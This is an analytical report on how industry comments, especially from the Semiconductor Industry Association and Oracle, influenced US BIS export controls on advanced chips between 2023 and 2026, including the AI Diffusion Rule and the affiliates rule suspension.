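Topics 19 to 43 cover the chip and computer entries, related license exceptions and the foreign direct product rules, which together largely determine which goods need a license. BIS published no tally of its decisions, so the count here is this report's own, based on BIS's replies and checked against the amended text where possible. BIS changed the rules in response to 12 of the 25 topics (19, 21 to 24, 27, 28, 30, 33 to 35 and 42). It answered six with only an explanation (20, 26, 29, 37, 40 and 41) and refused the requests in the other seven (25, 31, 32, 36, 38, 39 and 43).

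Some of these classifications are open to dispute. In Topic 20, a commenter worried that the phrase "bit-manipulation operations" in an old technical note could cover any data processing. BIS replied only by explaining its intent, but it dropped the phrase when it rewrote the notes. In Topic 35, a commenter complained that the foreign direct product rules were complex, and BIS offered a more widely usable form without simplifying the rules. In Topic 21, a commenter asked BIS to define a measure that it then removed. Depending on how these three are classified, 10 to 13 topics led to a change in the text.

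The 12 topics also overstate the number of changes, because BIS often answered several with the same amendment. They come down to six.

| Amendment | Topics | Effect on what needs a license |
|---|---|---|
| TPP and new technical notes replace the old formula | 21–24 | Clearer, and wider once BIS dropped the transfer-rate limit |
| Nine list entries gain a ".z" paragraph | 19, 30, 33, 42 | Mostly unchanged |
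| BIS removes an unintended national security control on computer technology | 27 | Narrower |
| BIS excludes technology for the "use" of certain computers | 28 | Narrower |
| A license exception for temporary exports becomes available for repairs | 34 | Slightly narrower |
| A model certificate works for all foreign direct product rules | 35 | Unchanged |

The ".z" paragraphs are the best evidence in the file that a comment caused a change, because BIS adopted a specific remedy that commenters had proposed. A general move in industry's direction would be much weaker evidence. The 2022 rule applied to items listed under 3A090 and its companion for computers, 4A090, and to anything "identified elsewhere" on the control list that matched their performance. A product with encryption functions might belong under 5A002, an encryption entry, and still need a license because of its computing power.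 Companies' compliance systems sort products by classification, so they could not easily pick out such items. Several commenters suggested that BIS either create new entries or add a paragraph to the existing ones. BIS added a paragraph to nine entries and labeled it with the letter z, which no entry yet used.

Even so, this success gave exporters no new sales. The commenter in Topic 33 had complained about losing License Exception ENC, which covers encryption products, and asked for paragraphs that would make the affected items easier to track. BIS created the paragraphs but specified in them that the items could not use the exception. It also required exporters to put the ".z" classification in their customs filings and, for hardware, on their invoices. Foreign manufacturers had asked for more such labeling because it helps them identify controlled parts, but it also made the controls easier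 to enforce.

The two corrections to computer technology relaxed the rules. Topic 27 concerned ECCN 4E001, which covers technical information about computers. When BIS created 4A090, information about those computers fell under an older national security control, so companies needed authorization to share it with nearly every country, and sometimes with their own foreign employees. BIS agreed that it had not intended this. SIA had raised the same point by comparing 4E001 with the entry for chip technology, which had no such control, but the wording of Topic 27 suggests that BIS was summarizing someone else's comment.

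In Topic 28, a commenter noted that BIS controlled information on using a computer with a 3A090 chip but not information on using the chip itself. BIS agreed to add an exclusion. It described the exclusion as covering 4A003 computers in that reply, but 4A090 computers in its reply to Topic 29.

Commenters identified the problem that led to the TPP formula, and one asked for a practical manual on calculating performance. BIS considered a guide with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee but decided to simplify the entry instead, and worked closely with the committee on the new technical notes. Industry probably influenced the formula through both the docket and the committee. SIA raised neither the TPP problem nor the ".z" problem in its filing, so the two largest changes in the table came from other commenters or from private discussions.

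### Clearer limits for "US persons"

BIS also responded to complaints about its restrictions on US citizens, permanent residents and companies. The 2022 rule required them to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved were outside US export jurisdiction. Commenters said they could not tell which activities counted as support. They warned that universities could lose research partnerships and Chinese students (Topic 65), and one company asked whether an American who only processed payments would need a license (Topic 68).

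BIS narrowed the restriction to people who authorize a shipment, deliver the goods or service them. It excluded certain administrative and clerical work and confirmed that published information and fundamental research were outside the rule (Topic 77). In Topic 60, it said it had narrowed the provision "where warranted". But it also extended the restriction from China and Macau to every country under a US arms embargo, and to facilities belonging to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in those countries.

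SIA had asked for much the same clarification and listed examples including invoicing, tax work, legal advice and human resources. On January 25, 2023, twelve days after SIA filed, BIS published guidance on the scope of the restriction, much of which it later wrote into the rule. SIA's list more likely supported work under way than prompted the guidance, because BIS had already issued an initial set of answers on the subject, and twelve days is very little time for an agency to turn a comment into official guidance.

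### What BIS refused

Most of the refused requests would have removed goods, people or uses from the controls:

- Topic 25: A commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian computers that happen to contain a single 3A090 chip. BIS replied that companies could then evade the chip controls by putting chips into larger products.
- Topic 36: A commenter wanted the China-focused foreign direct product rules to cover only items that already needed a license for China. BIS said that it had set their scope according to current security concerns.
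- Topic 43: A commenter called the new foreign direct product rule for advanced chips redundant. BIS answered that an older rule did not reach some of the same items.
- Topic 49: A commenter asked for license exceptions covering equipment that Chinese buyers had lawfully received before October 7, 2022, where the buyer's end use had since become restricted. BIS refused because spare parts would keep the equipment running.
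- Topic 67: A commenter wanted BIS to control only exports, not the activities of Americans. BIS said that it needed all its regulatory tools.

BIS allowed temporary transfers for inspection and repair where a license requirement depended only on the type of item (Topic 34), but refused the same relief where the requirement depended on a worrying end use, such as a Chinese supercomputer (Topic 49). It was willing to make legitimate maintenance easier, but not where maintenance would preserve the capability that the rule was meant to deny.

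In Topic 31, BIS refused a commenter's more symbolic request to move the new entries to the 900 series, which is for controls that the United States imposes alone. It refused because it planned to submit the controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. By renumbering the entries, BIS would have conceded that the controls were unilateral, which was SIA's main complaint about the rule.

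When a commenter questioned the legality of the foreign direct product rules (Topic 39), BIS replied in a single sentence that the rules were consistent with its governing statute, and gave almost no reasons. The short answer carried fairly little legal risk because BIS is exempt from most judicial review.

### What BIS tightened

While answering these comments, BIS made the controls considerably broader. Apart from changing the chip test, it mainly extended the license requirement to more countries. The 2022 requirement covered China and Macau. The 2023 version added the countries in three groups that BIS maintains because of national security concerns, missile proliferation or arms embargoes, except for close partners on two other lists. BIS reviews applications for most of the added countries with a presumption of approval, so many buyers faced paperwork and delay rather than a ban. The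 change also gave BIS a record of chips moving through places from which buyers might divert them to China.

The parent-company rule had more force because it applied worldwide to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers abroad. A commenter had pointed out in Topic 46 that a Chinese customer could also rent chips that someone else owns, but BIS left that gap open.

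None of the topics includes a request for the density test or the parent-company rule. BIS attributed its tightening to public reporting, comments and intelligence, and elsewhere credited its own enforcement experience and talks with allies. Some comments did support stricter controls. In five of the 78 topics (11, 12, 16, 46 and 69), commenters backed the controls or identified ways around them, such as American investors helping Chinese chip firms, so the docket was not solely a channel for industry.

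BIS estimated that the revision would add only about 200 license applications a year. In 2022 it had predicted 1,700 a year, and it received fewer than that. The low figures do not show that the controls had little effect, because licensing data omit sales that companies never attempt. SIA had warned that many companies would not apply at all because denial was almost certain.

### Notified Advanced Computing

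BIS paired the stricter test with a new license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). To use it for China, an exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment. Several agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notice. If none objects, the exporter receives a confirmation number and may ship without a license. The exception does not cover military users or uses. Exporters to the newly added countries outside the arms-embargo group can use it without notifying BIS.

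The treatment of a chip bound for China depends on both its performance and its market.

| Chip | Designed or marketed for data centers | Not designed or marketed for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | License, with a presumption of denial | NAC notice |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,799 and density of 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial | Outside 3A090 |
| Within the limits of 3A090.b | NAC notice | Outside 3A090 |

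The A800 falls in the top left cell, so Nvidia could not use the exception for it. The exception mainly benefited companies that sold high-end gaming cards or mid-range data-center chips. In its heading for the provision, BIS describes it as being for "Consumer-Grade ICs", or integrated circuits. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, fifteen times the number of additional license applications it expected.

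For gaming cards, however, the exception only eased a restriction that the same revision had created. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, but it has no fast links to other chips, so it fell below the 2022 transfer-rate threshold and outside 3A090. The card became controlled when BIS dropped that threshold. The exception let sellers keep supplying it to China if officials did not object within 25 days, which still left them worse off than under the 2022 rule.

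SIA may have influenced the lighter treatment of consumer products. It had warned that fixed thresholds would gradually catch laptops, phones and cars as ordinary chips improved, and asked whether the limits would change over time. BIS said in Topic 10 that it would review them. BIS also said the exclusion for weaker consumer chips was meant to keep the entry from covering more of them over time, which is very close to SIA's concern. But the similarity is only suggestive, because no topic records a request for the exception itself and BIS had its own reasons to keep its limited staff focused on data-center chips.

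### Workability and scope

Industry was much more successful in making the rule workable than in narrowing it. Commenters obtained a usable formula, clearer classifications, a delay before most provisions took effect and firmer limits on the duties of individual Americans. The reductions in scope were minor: two corrections to computer technology, an exception for repairs and some relief for universities and office staff. BIS refused requests that would have narrowed the rule further, and it extended the rule on the points that mattered most to Nvidia.

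Of the 25 topics, 12 (48 percent) led to changes, which is close to the 42 percent that the Mercatus Center found for issues raised about major domestic rules. The comparison is rough because BIS decided how to divide the comments into topics, but it gives no sign that chip companies had unusual power over this rule, at least through the docket.

Some of the changes that made the rule more workable also made the controls stronger. A single formula leaves companies less room to argue that a chip falls below the threshold. Commenters, including SIA, had asked BIS to update its list of "red flags", the warning signs that oblige an exporter to investigate a customer before shipping. BIS added five, which gave companies the specific examples they wanted but also more duties. One applies when a chip factory receives an order from a company based in an embargoed country for a chip with more than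 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The factory must then establish that the chip is not controlled or seek a license.

Lobbying probably does not explain every change in industry's favor. BIS described reducing complexity as one of its own objectives, and it had good reason to want a simple test because it depends on companies to classify their products correctly. The ".z" paragraphs and the correction in Topic 27 are the clearest cases of influence, because commenters identified a specific defect and BIS fixed it. The effect of lobbying on the TPP formula is harder to isolate, because the comments, the advisory committee and BIS's wish to prevent evasion all favored the same change.

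BIS issued the revision as another interim final rule and ended the preamble with seven questions for the public. It asked how to define data-center chips more precisely. It also asked for designs for chips that could be exempt from 3A090 because their hardware prevented buyers from combining large numbers of them. Its example was a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with the outside in at least one direction. BIS was therefore considering transfer rate as a basis for exempting chips, although the same rule had dropped it as a basis for controlling them. Companies had until December 18, 2023 to respond.

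## Requests repeated from filing to filing, 2024 to 2025

On January 17, 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) answered five of the seven questions at the end of BIS's October 2023 revision. It opposed exempting chips whose hardware stops buyers from combining large numbers of them. The SIA wrote that customers would avoid American chips with such features for fear that the US government could monitor them. It also thought tracking chips this way was highly unlikely to be possible, since the industry ships over a trillion a year. That figure covers all chips, but BIS had asked about the small share that 3A090 controls.

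SIA commented on further interim final rules in April and November 2024 and in March and October 2025, in addition to its April 2025 comments on the AI Diffusion Rule. A series of filings shows which requests an association dropped, which it softened and which it kept making after officials had passed over them. BIS may overlook a request once, but leaving it out of the next rule too starts to look like a refusal.

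### Which requests came back

In April 2024 SIA wrote that it was repeating comments that BIS "has not yet addressed". All nine requests it listed then about the 2023 chip rule had appeared in its January filing, most in nearly the same words. Timing explains some of the repetition. BIS published its corrections on April 4, eleven weeks after the January filing, and SIA knew in January that BIS was planning them.

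A request that disappears from later filings is harder to interpret, because the agency may have granted it, or the association may have abandoned it or pursued it in private. In January, SIA pointed out that BIS had left several subparagraphs out of one ".z" entry. SIA did not raise the point again in April, probably because BIS had added the missing subparagraphs.

| Request | Filing | Later text | Outcome |
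|---|---|---|---|
| Publish proposed rules first | January 2024 | BIS proposed new military end-user controls in July 2024, but issued both 2025 rules discussed below as interim final rules | Mostly refused |
| Define "headquartered" in an arms-embargoed country | January and April 2024 | BIS used the term again in January 2025 | Unmet when SIA repeated it |
| Replace advance notice with bulk approval and later reports | January and April 2024 | A second exception without notice, with notice kept for exports to China | Met in small part |
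| Exempt chips sold at retail from 3A090 | January and April 2024 | No such exemption in the April 2024 rule | Unmet when SIA repeated it |
| Keep and widen relief for foreign employees | January and April 2024 | Companies may share gate-all-around technology with existing foreign staff (September 2024) | Partly met |
| Clarify which chip masks the equipment controls cover | April 2024 | A new entry for the most advanced masks, with a worldwide license requirement (September 2024) | Clearer but stricter |
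| Persuade allies to adopt the same controls | All five | An exception for countries with equivalent controls (September 2024) | Partly met |
| Name risky customers instead of describing warning signs | January 2024 | Lists of approved designers and packagers (January 2025) | Met in reverse |
| Exempt small chips, prototypes and test chips from the foundry rule | March 2025 | Fewer ways around the foundry presumption (November 2026) | Rule tightened |
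| Delay the affiliates rule by at least 60 days | October 2025 | Suspension until January 10, 2027 | Exceeded, for another reason |
| Narrow the affiliates rule using evidence of diversion | October 2025 | Suspended text unchanged | Undecided |

Some requests shrank as SIA repeated them. In January 2023 it asked BIS to return to proposed rules as its normal practice. A year later it asked for them "when possible" and welcomed the Commerce Department's plan to revive the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Export Administration, a panel through which companies could advise on controls. In April 2024 it pressed Commerce to appoint the panel's members and hold a first meeting by the end of June. In March 2025 it complained that the Biden administration had promised the panel but not delivered it. By October 2025 it was asking only for unspecified "mechanisms" for consulting industry and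 a review of BIS's existing advisory committees.

SIA also narrowed its request on purchase orders, which exporters needed to use the Notified Advanced Computing exception (NAC). In January 2024 it asked BIS to drop the requirement or accept a contract or letter of intent instead. In April it asked BIS only to confirm that the order could come after the notice if it came before the export.

SIA did not soften its request to extend NAC to data-center chips with a TPP below 4,800 and a performance density of 5.92 or more. It wrote in both filings that it saw no "logical reason" to exclude these chips, and in April it invited BIS to provide one. BIS had already explained the purpose of the density test in 2023, but SIA instead argued that BIS did not control chips of the same performance at all if they were not designed or sold for data centers.

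Between January and April, SIA also added evidence for its earlier warning that foreign customers were designing American parts out of their products. It added a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose researchers found that American suppliers struggled to replace the Chinese customers they lost. It also cited plans in Shanghai and Guangdong that set minimum shares of domestic computing power for new facilities. The paper bears directly on lost sales. The Chinese plans are weaker evidence because China was already replacing foreign technology before the chip controls existed. One of the news reports SIA cited on that effort dates from December 2019.

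### The April 2024 corrections

In January 2024 SIA complained that the advance notice that NAC required for exports to China was "effectively a new license requirement". It proposed that BIS review each product and customer once, approve shipments in bulk and collect reports afterwards, as it does for encryption products. It also asked for a formal review procedure with a right of appeal.

In April 2024 BIS split the exception in two. NAC kept the notice requirement for exports to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), requires no notice. It covers shipments to the other countries BIS added to the controls in 2023, and transfers inside China, such as a distributor delivering an eligible gaming card to a local retailer.

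This moved only slightly towards industry's request. Exporters to the newly added countries had not needed to give notice under the 2023 version either, so for them BIS mostly gave an existing permission a separate name. Exporters to China, who bore the burden SIA had complained about, still had to notify BIS and wait. SIA repeated its requests for bulk approval, later reporting and appeals.

SIA also asked BIS to fix a gap in the text of the new exception, ACA. ACA did not clearly cover, for example, a sale within Vietnam to a Chinese company's Vietnamese subsidiary, although BIS's preamble suggested that officials had meant to allow such transfers.

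In the same document, BIS also tightened its position on supply chains. It revised four of its earlier replies to comments on the companion rule for chipmaking equipment, and in one it wrote that a manufacturer that restructures its supply chain "to avoid a license requirement" would need a license. SIA objected that the law forbids acts done with "intent to evade", which it understood to mean deception. It cited Weatherford, an oilfield services company that disguised shipments to Iran, Syria and Cuba, and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which used front companies to supply Iran and North Korea. SIA argued that openly arranging a supply chain so that no controlled item passes through it was no different from lawful tax planning.

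BIS worried, plausibly, that a company could be honest in its paperwork and still route American parts through a third country into Chinese chipmaking machines. But SIA had a good case that BIS could not require a license for a supply chain containing nothing under US jurisdiction, whatever the company's motive. SIA asked BIS to withdraw the replies and, if officials still wanted a broader meaning of evasion, to publish a proposed rule with a definition and examples.

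In January, SIA had asked BIS about a closely related point, supply chains that run through third countries. It submitted two sets of draft answers, one strict and one lenient, and asked which was right. This was a risk because officials may settle such a question in the stricter direction.

### Gate-all-around transistors and masks

BIS's next rule in the series, in September 2024, covered technology for gate-all-around transistors. The gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side, giving better control as transistors shrink. Chipmakers are adopting this design because the previous one, the fin transistor, is becoming too costly to shrink further.

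SIA's November 2024 response was the friendliest of the series. It commended BIS for coordinating the new controls in the September rule with partner countries and for creating an exception for exports to countries that adopted equivalent controls. In April, SIA had wanted allies to match the United States on the list of items, the exceptions, the licensing policy and the restrictions on particular users, and to promise not to undercut each other's license refusals. The September rule dealt mainly with the list and the exceptions. Allies still generally lacked equivalent restrictions on users, and SIA complained about this again in October 2025.

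The rule also somewhat eased limits on sharing technology with foreign employees. US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even inside an American office. The 2023 chip rule excluded such "deemed exports" from its new license requirement. In January 2024 SIA asked BIS to keep the exclusion and extend it to two neighboring technology entries, citing a projected shortage of 67,000 semiconductor workers by 2030. In September BIS let companies share gate-all-around technology with foreign staff they already employed. SIA thanked BIS, then asked whether this covered only employees who had access to the technology before the rule.

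BIS's treatment of masks is a better example of an agency learning from comments. A mask is a plate patterned with part of a chip's layout, and chipmakers shine light onto it to print the pattern on silicon. In April 2024 BIS said it was extending its equipment controls to masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced printing method, and cited entry 3B001.j. SIA pointed out that this entry covers only the blank plates used to make EUV masks, while the entries for finished masks were not specific to EUV. It asked BIS to confirm that finished masks under those entries remained exempt.

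Five months later BIS created entry 3B001.q for finished EUV masks and required a license for them worldwide. SIA may have helped officials see the gap, but BIS was also matching controls that partner countries were introducing and might have added the entry anyway. In November SIA argued that the resulting rules were inconsistent because masks for some of the most sensitive chips needed fewer licenses than EUV masks for less sensitive ones. It asked BIS to apply the lighter standard to both.

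### From guidance to a presumption

BIS opened the summary of its January 2025 due diligence rule by saying that it acted "in response to requests from the public" for more procedures on advanced chips. The commenters had a real problem, because a foundry makes chips that other companies design and may not know how powerful the finished product will be. Its contract may bar it from examining the design file, which may not settle the question anyway.

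The warning sign that BIS gave foundries in 2023 also left a gap. A customer could order a silicon die just below its limit of 50 billion transistors, then have another company package several of them into a product above the 3A090 limits. BIS also found that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach those limits on their own. It wrote that the risk was "not hypothetical", citing persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

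Under the new rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that any advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The presumption covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometer generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, which takes in a great many ordinary products. Because 3A090.a chips then needed a license for every destination, a foundry that could not overcome the presumption could not simply ship. It had three ways to do so:

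- An approved or authorized designer attests that the chip is not a 3A090.a chip.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the transistor count.

BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies and 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. A wider group of designers based in Taiwan and certain allied countries counted as "authorized" until April 13, 2026, if they agreed to give foundries information for quarterly reports to BIS. After that date, a designer also had to have applied for approval, and its authorized status would lapse 180 days after it applied.

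For example, Nvidia can vouch for its own chips, but a small designer in Singapore, which was outside the authorized group, cannot. If the designer orders a network chip with 20 billion transistors, the foundry must package the chip itself or send it to an approved packager.

In January 2024 SIA called the existing warning sign helpful but said that a published list of entities would be more useful, because companies already check customers against government lists. It evidently meant a list of customers to avoid. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies in China and Singapore to such a list, but its due diligence rule that month listed the companies that foundries could trust and applied a binding presumption against everyone else, backed by a license requirement. The public had asked for guidance, so BIS's reference to public requests suggests that it read the comments but is weak evidence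 that it yielded to them. Large designers on the approved list still gained an advantage over smaller rivals that had to apply or rely on someone else's attestation.

SIA did not ask BIS to abandon the presumption in March 2025. It asked for exceptions:

- Chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to train AI.
- Multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. If BIS still wanted a limit, SIA suggested 600 dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user.
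- Test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes.
- "Dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help to keep manufacturing even across the chip.
- Subsidiaries of approved companies, which the rule did not mention.

SIA also identified a circular requirement. In some cases, a foundry needed an approved packager's statement about the finished chip before it could send that packager the unfinished one. BIS has tended to fix precise defects like this one, which an outsider without factory experience would be unlikely to notice.

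BIS returned to the presumption in November 2026 and, according to Morrison Foerster, narrowed the ways to overcome it for chips from designers that were neither approved nor authorized.

### The affiliates rule and the truce

On September 29, 2025, BIS issued a rule that extended the license requirements for listed parties to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by one or more of them, directly or through other firms. BIS added the stakes together, so two listed companies holding 30 and 25 percent of a third would bring it under the rule. The rule applied to BIS's Entity List, its list of military end users, and certain people and companies under Treasury sanctions, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025).

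SIA filed its objections on October 29. It estimated that the rule would restrict thousands, possibly tens of thousands, more companies, many of them in unrelated civilian businesses. Foreign suppliers could then take the sales. It asked BIS to cover only the affiliates of listed companies with a record or significant risk of diverting goods, and to delay the rule by at least 60 days while companies updated their screening software.

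SIA had earlier sought an objective test, based on public information, for where a company is "headquartered". A 50 percent ownership threshold is objective, but SIA now argued that owners in some countries hide their stakes and that commercial databases contain conflicting information. SIA argued more consistently that the government should name the restricted companies so that exporters did not have to identify them.

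The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in a television interview that the government would suspend the rule for a year. ArentFox Schiff (2025) noted that the announcement did not come from BIS. A White House fact sheet followed on November 1, after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea. *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the suspension as part of an exchange with China.

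SIA had asked for 60 days and received a year. In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), BIS wrote that it "did not consider public comments" on the rule, and would do so in later rulemakings. This statement is unusually strong evidence that the filing did not cause the change, though comparing only the request with the result would make the suspension look like one of the association's greatest successes. The statement does not rule out private lobbying, since companies had a month to complain to the Treasury or the White House before the suspension.

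SIA also obtained none of the changes it wanted to the rule itself. BIS scheduled the same provisions to return automatically on November 10, 2026. It estimated that the suspension would save companies only 245 license applications, which seems inconsistent with tens of thousands of newly restricted firms. Both figures could be right if most companies would have dropped a doubtful customer rather than apply for a license.

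The provisions did not return on schedule. On September 23, 2026, Bessent announced that the trade truce would be extended to January 10, 2027 (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). On November 9, BIS extended the suspension to the same date. In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS repeated that it had not considered the comments. China also extended the suspension of its own measures on November 9, including export controls on 16 American entities (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, state-run Global Times, 2026). More than a year after filing, SIA had no official answer, and the timing of the rule still depended on the truce.

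### What the filings leave out

The most important technical question, which BIS had asked in 2023, was how to adjust the limits in 3A090 so that they covered only chips of concern for training large AI systems. SIA offered its retail exemption but said that more precise limits should be a subject for "additional discussion" in forums such as the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee. The docket shows this suggestion but not what SIA's members then told the committee.

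BIS also let commenters on the January 2025 rule keep business information confidential if they justified doing so. SIA's public filings contain few figures about individual companies. In October 2025, SIA said that members had licenses "worth billions of dollars" awaiting review, but it didn't name a company or a product. The most persuasive evidence that a rule was reducing sales would probably be submitted confidentially or shared in private meetings.

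An association's filing also hides disagreement among its members. In January 2024 SIA asked BIS to speed up licenses for competing products whenever it approved one company's product. SIA said companies were relying on rumors and market research to learn what BIS would approve. The members most likely to want this change were those whose rivals had already received a license, but SIA presented it as the view of the whole industry.

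## Public letters and reporting: the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how much AI computing power most countries could buy. By then trade associations and companies had been attacking the rule in public for almost a month, and Oracle, a cloud company, had evidently obtained a draft. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. No other change to the chip controls gave industry so much relief at once. The evidence about why this happened is mostly letters, blog posts and news reports, which show what people asked for much more clearly than why officials acted.

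### How the rule worked

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send the most powerful chips, those in paragraph 3A090.a, anywhere in the world. It divided destinations into three groups, which exporters came to call tiers.

The first tier contained the United States and 18 others: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark. Companies based in these places could keep buying chips without a license under a new exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). They first had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from other tiers, or rent those companies enough computing power to train the largest models. The third tier was China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, where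 BIS kept its strict rules unchanged.

Every other country, including India and Luxembourg, fell into the middle tier, where the rule had its main effect. BIS would normally approve licenses until a country had received chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, the cap for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse them after that. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its cap raised to up to twice that amount.

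Buyers could also buy chips outside the country cap. For scale, Nvidia's H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800.

| Route for chips going to the middle tier | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a license | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Approved "national" data-center operator | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
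| Approved "universal" data-center operator | 25 percent of the company's own computing power outside the first tier, and 7 percent in any one country there | No fixed number |

Nearly all the fixed limits equal round numbers of H100s, so officials probably set them by counting those chips. BIS wrote that it set the national operators' limits about 12 months behind the cluster size the most advanced models would need. Only companies from first-tier countries could become universal operators, and American ones also had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States.

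Two other provisions outlasted the caps. An exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) let private companies outside the third tier receive chips to develop, produce or store them, and BIS did not count those shipments against any cap. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination, so a chip made in Taiwan with American technology would fall under US controls wherever the seller sent it.

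The rule also controlled the weights of advanced AI models through a new entry, ECCN 4E091, which covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for companies from outside the first tier. Companies from first-tier countries could store weights in most of the world if the facility met security standards. BIS exempted any model whose developer had published the weights, and any closed model less capable than the best published one, so the control would have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. BIS placed no new limits on using a model over the internet.

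### The case for the rule

Earlier chip controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips away from the military and intelligence services of China and similar countries. In the AI Diffusion Rule's preamble, BIS argued that large numbers of chips posed a separate danger that could arise almost anywhere. Developers need large clusters to train the most capable models, and such models might help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Model weights were riskier still, because a thief could copy them instantly and nobody could recover them.

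BIS concluded that it needed a worldwide license requirement to see where chips went. It intended the caps to steer the largest clusters towards safer countries while leaving middle-tier buyers enough chips to train models just short of the frontier. The higher limits for approved operators gave companies a reason to accept security conditions. BIS also wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread around the world.

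The House China Select Committee (2025) publicly supported the rule before it came out. On January 2, its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, urged Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to go ahead, though they acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" about the draft's complexity. They also wanted BIS to refuse advanced chips to any country with a Chinese military base and to restrict model weights for countries that hosted Huawei's cloud infrastructure. BIS used neither test to sort countries in the published rule.

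The two sides disagreed mainly about what buyers would do if they were refused American chips. If Chinese suppliers could fill the gap, a cap would lose American companies sales and gain Washington little, but otherwise buyers would have to accept American security terms. Oracle's main technical argument was that a buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. That is true within limits, but a cluster of weaker chips needs more power and more connections, and China would have had to make enough chips to export. BIS's position depended on how quickly those obstacles would shrink.

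### What the draft contained

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, gave the most detailed public description of the draft. *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), published on December 19, described more than 200 pages with country quotas, approved data-center operators and a control on AI models that exempted open ones. All of this appeared in the published rule. Breaking Defense (2025) inferred from a second post that Glueck had read a near-final draft.

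Oracle's posts show two changes between draft and publication, the first of which is to the list of trusted countries. A footnote in the December post lists 20 countries besides the United States, but the published rule has 18, leaving out Poland and Switzerland. The footnote was probably correct, because Glueck also mocked the draft for favoring Switzerland. He still gave the number as 20 on January 5, so BIS may have dropped the two countries in the last eight days before publication. The change went against the wishes of industry, which had complained that the list left out too many friendly countries.

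The second change gave companies more time. Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, wrote that the rule would take effect 60 days after publication. The published version gave companies 120 days to comply, and an extra eight months for some of the security conditions on model weights. BIS said it wanted to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. Its explanation refers to the export control statute's call for predictable rules and does not mention the letters, though nearly all of them include a complaint about speed.

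The extra 60 days moved the compliance date from mid-March 2025, before most industry groups had filed their comments, to May 15. This gave the incoming administration almost four months to decide what to do with the rule before companies had to follow it.

Several other possible changes cannot be recovered:

- Glueck wrote that buyers in trusted countries would have to report twice a year. The published AIA exception required a one-time certificate, which the seller sent to BIS only for very large buyers. BIS may have dropped the reports, or Glueck may have had in mind the manufacturing exception, under which companies had to update their records every six months.
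- He described the small-order exception as having limits for each country. The published limit applied to each buyer. He may have confused the exception with the country caps.
- Nvidia's Finkle objected that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers, according to TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*. In the published rule, an existing exception covered chips not designed or marketed for data centers in every country outside the third tier. Glueck listed that exception among the draft's many acronyms, but did not say how many countries it covered.

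The trade associations knew less about the draft text than Oracle did. SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024) is a joint letter from five of them, including SIA and ITI, to the White House chief of staff and the national security adviser. It refers to "reports of a forthcoming" rule. The associations warned that exporters would have to add up global sales, including those of foreign competitors, to know whether a country had reached its cap. In the published rule, BIS kept the count itself, based on the licenses it had granted, and promised to post the totals online. Officials may have been responding to the objection, but it is equally possible that the associations misunderstood a draft they had not seen.

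They also argued that the rule's economic importance would require public participation. This was a weak legal argument because the export control statute exempts BIS from that duty, however costly a rule is. Their doubt that BIS had enough staff to run a worldwide licensing system was more serious. BIS predicted that the rule would add only about 800 submissions.

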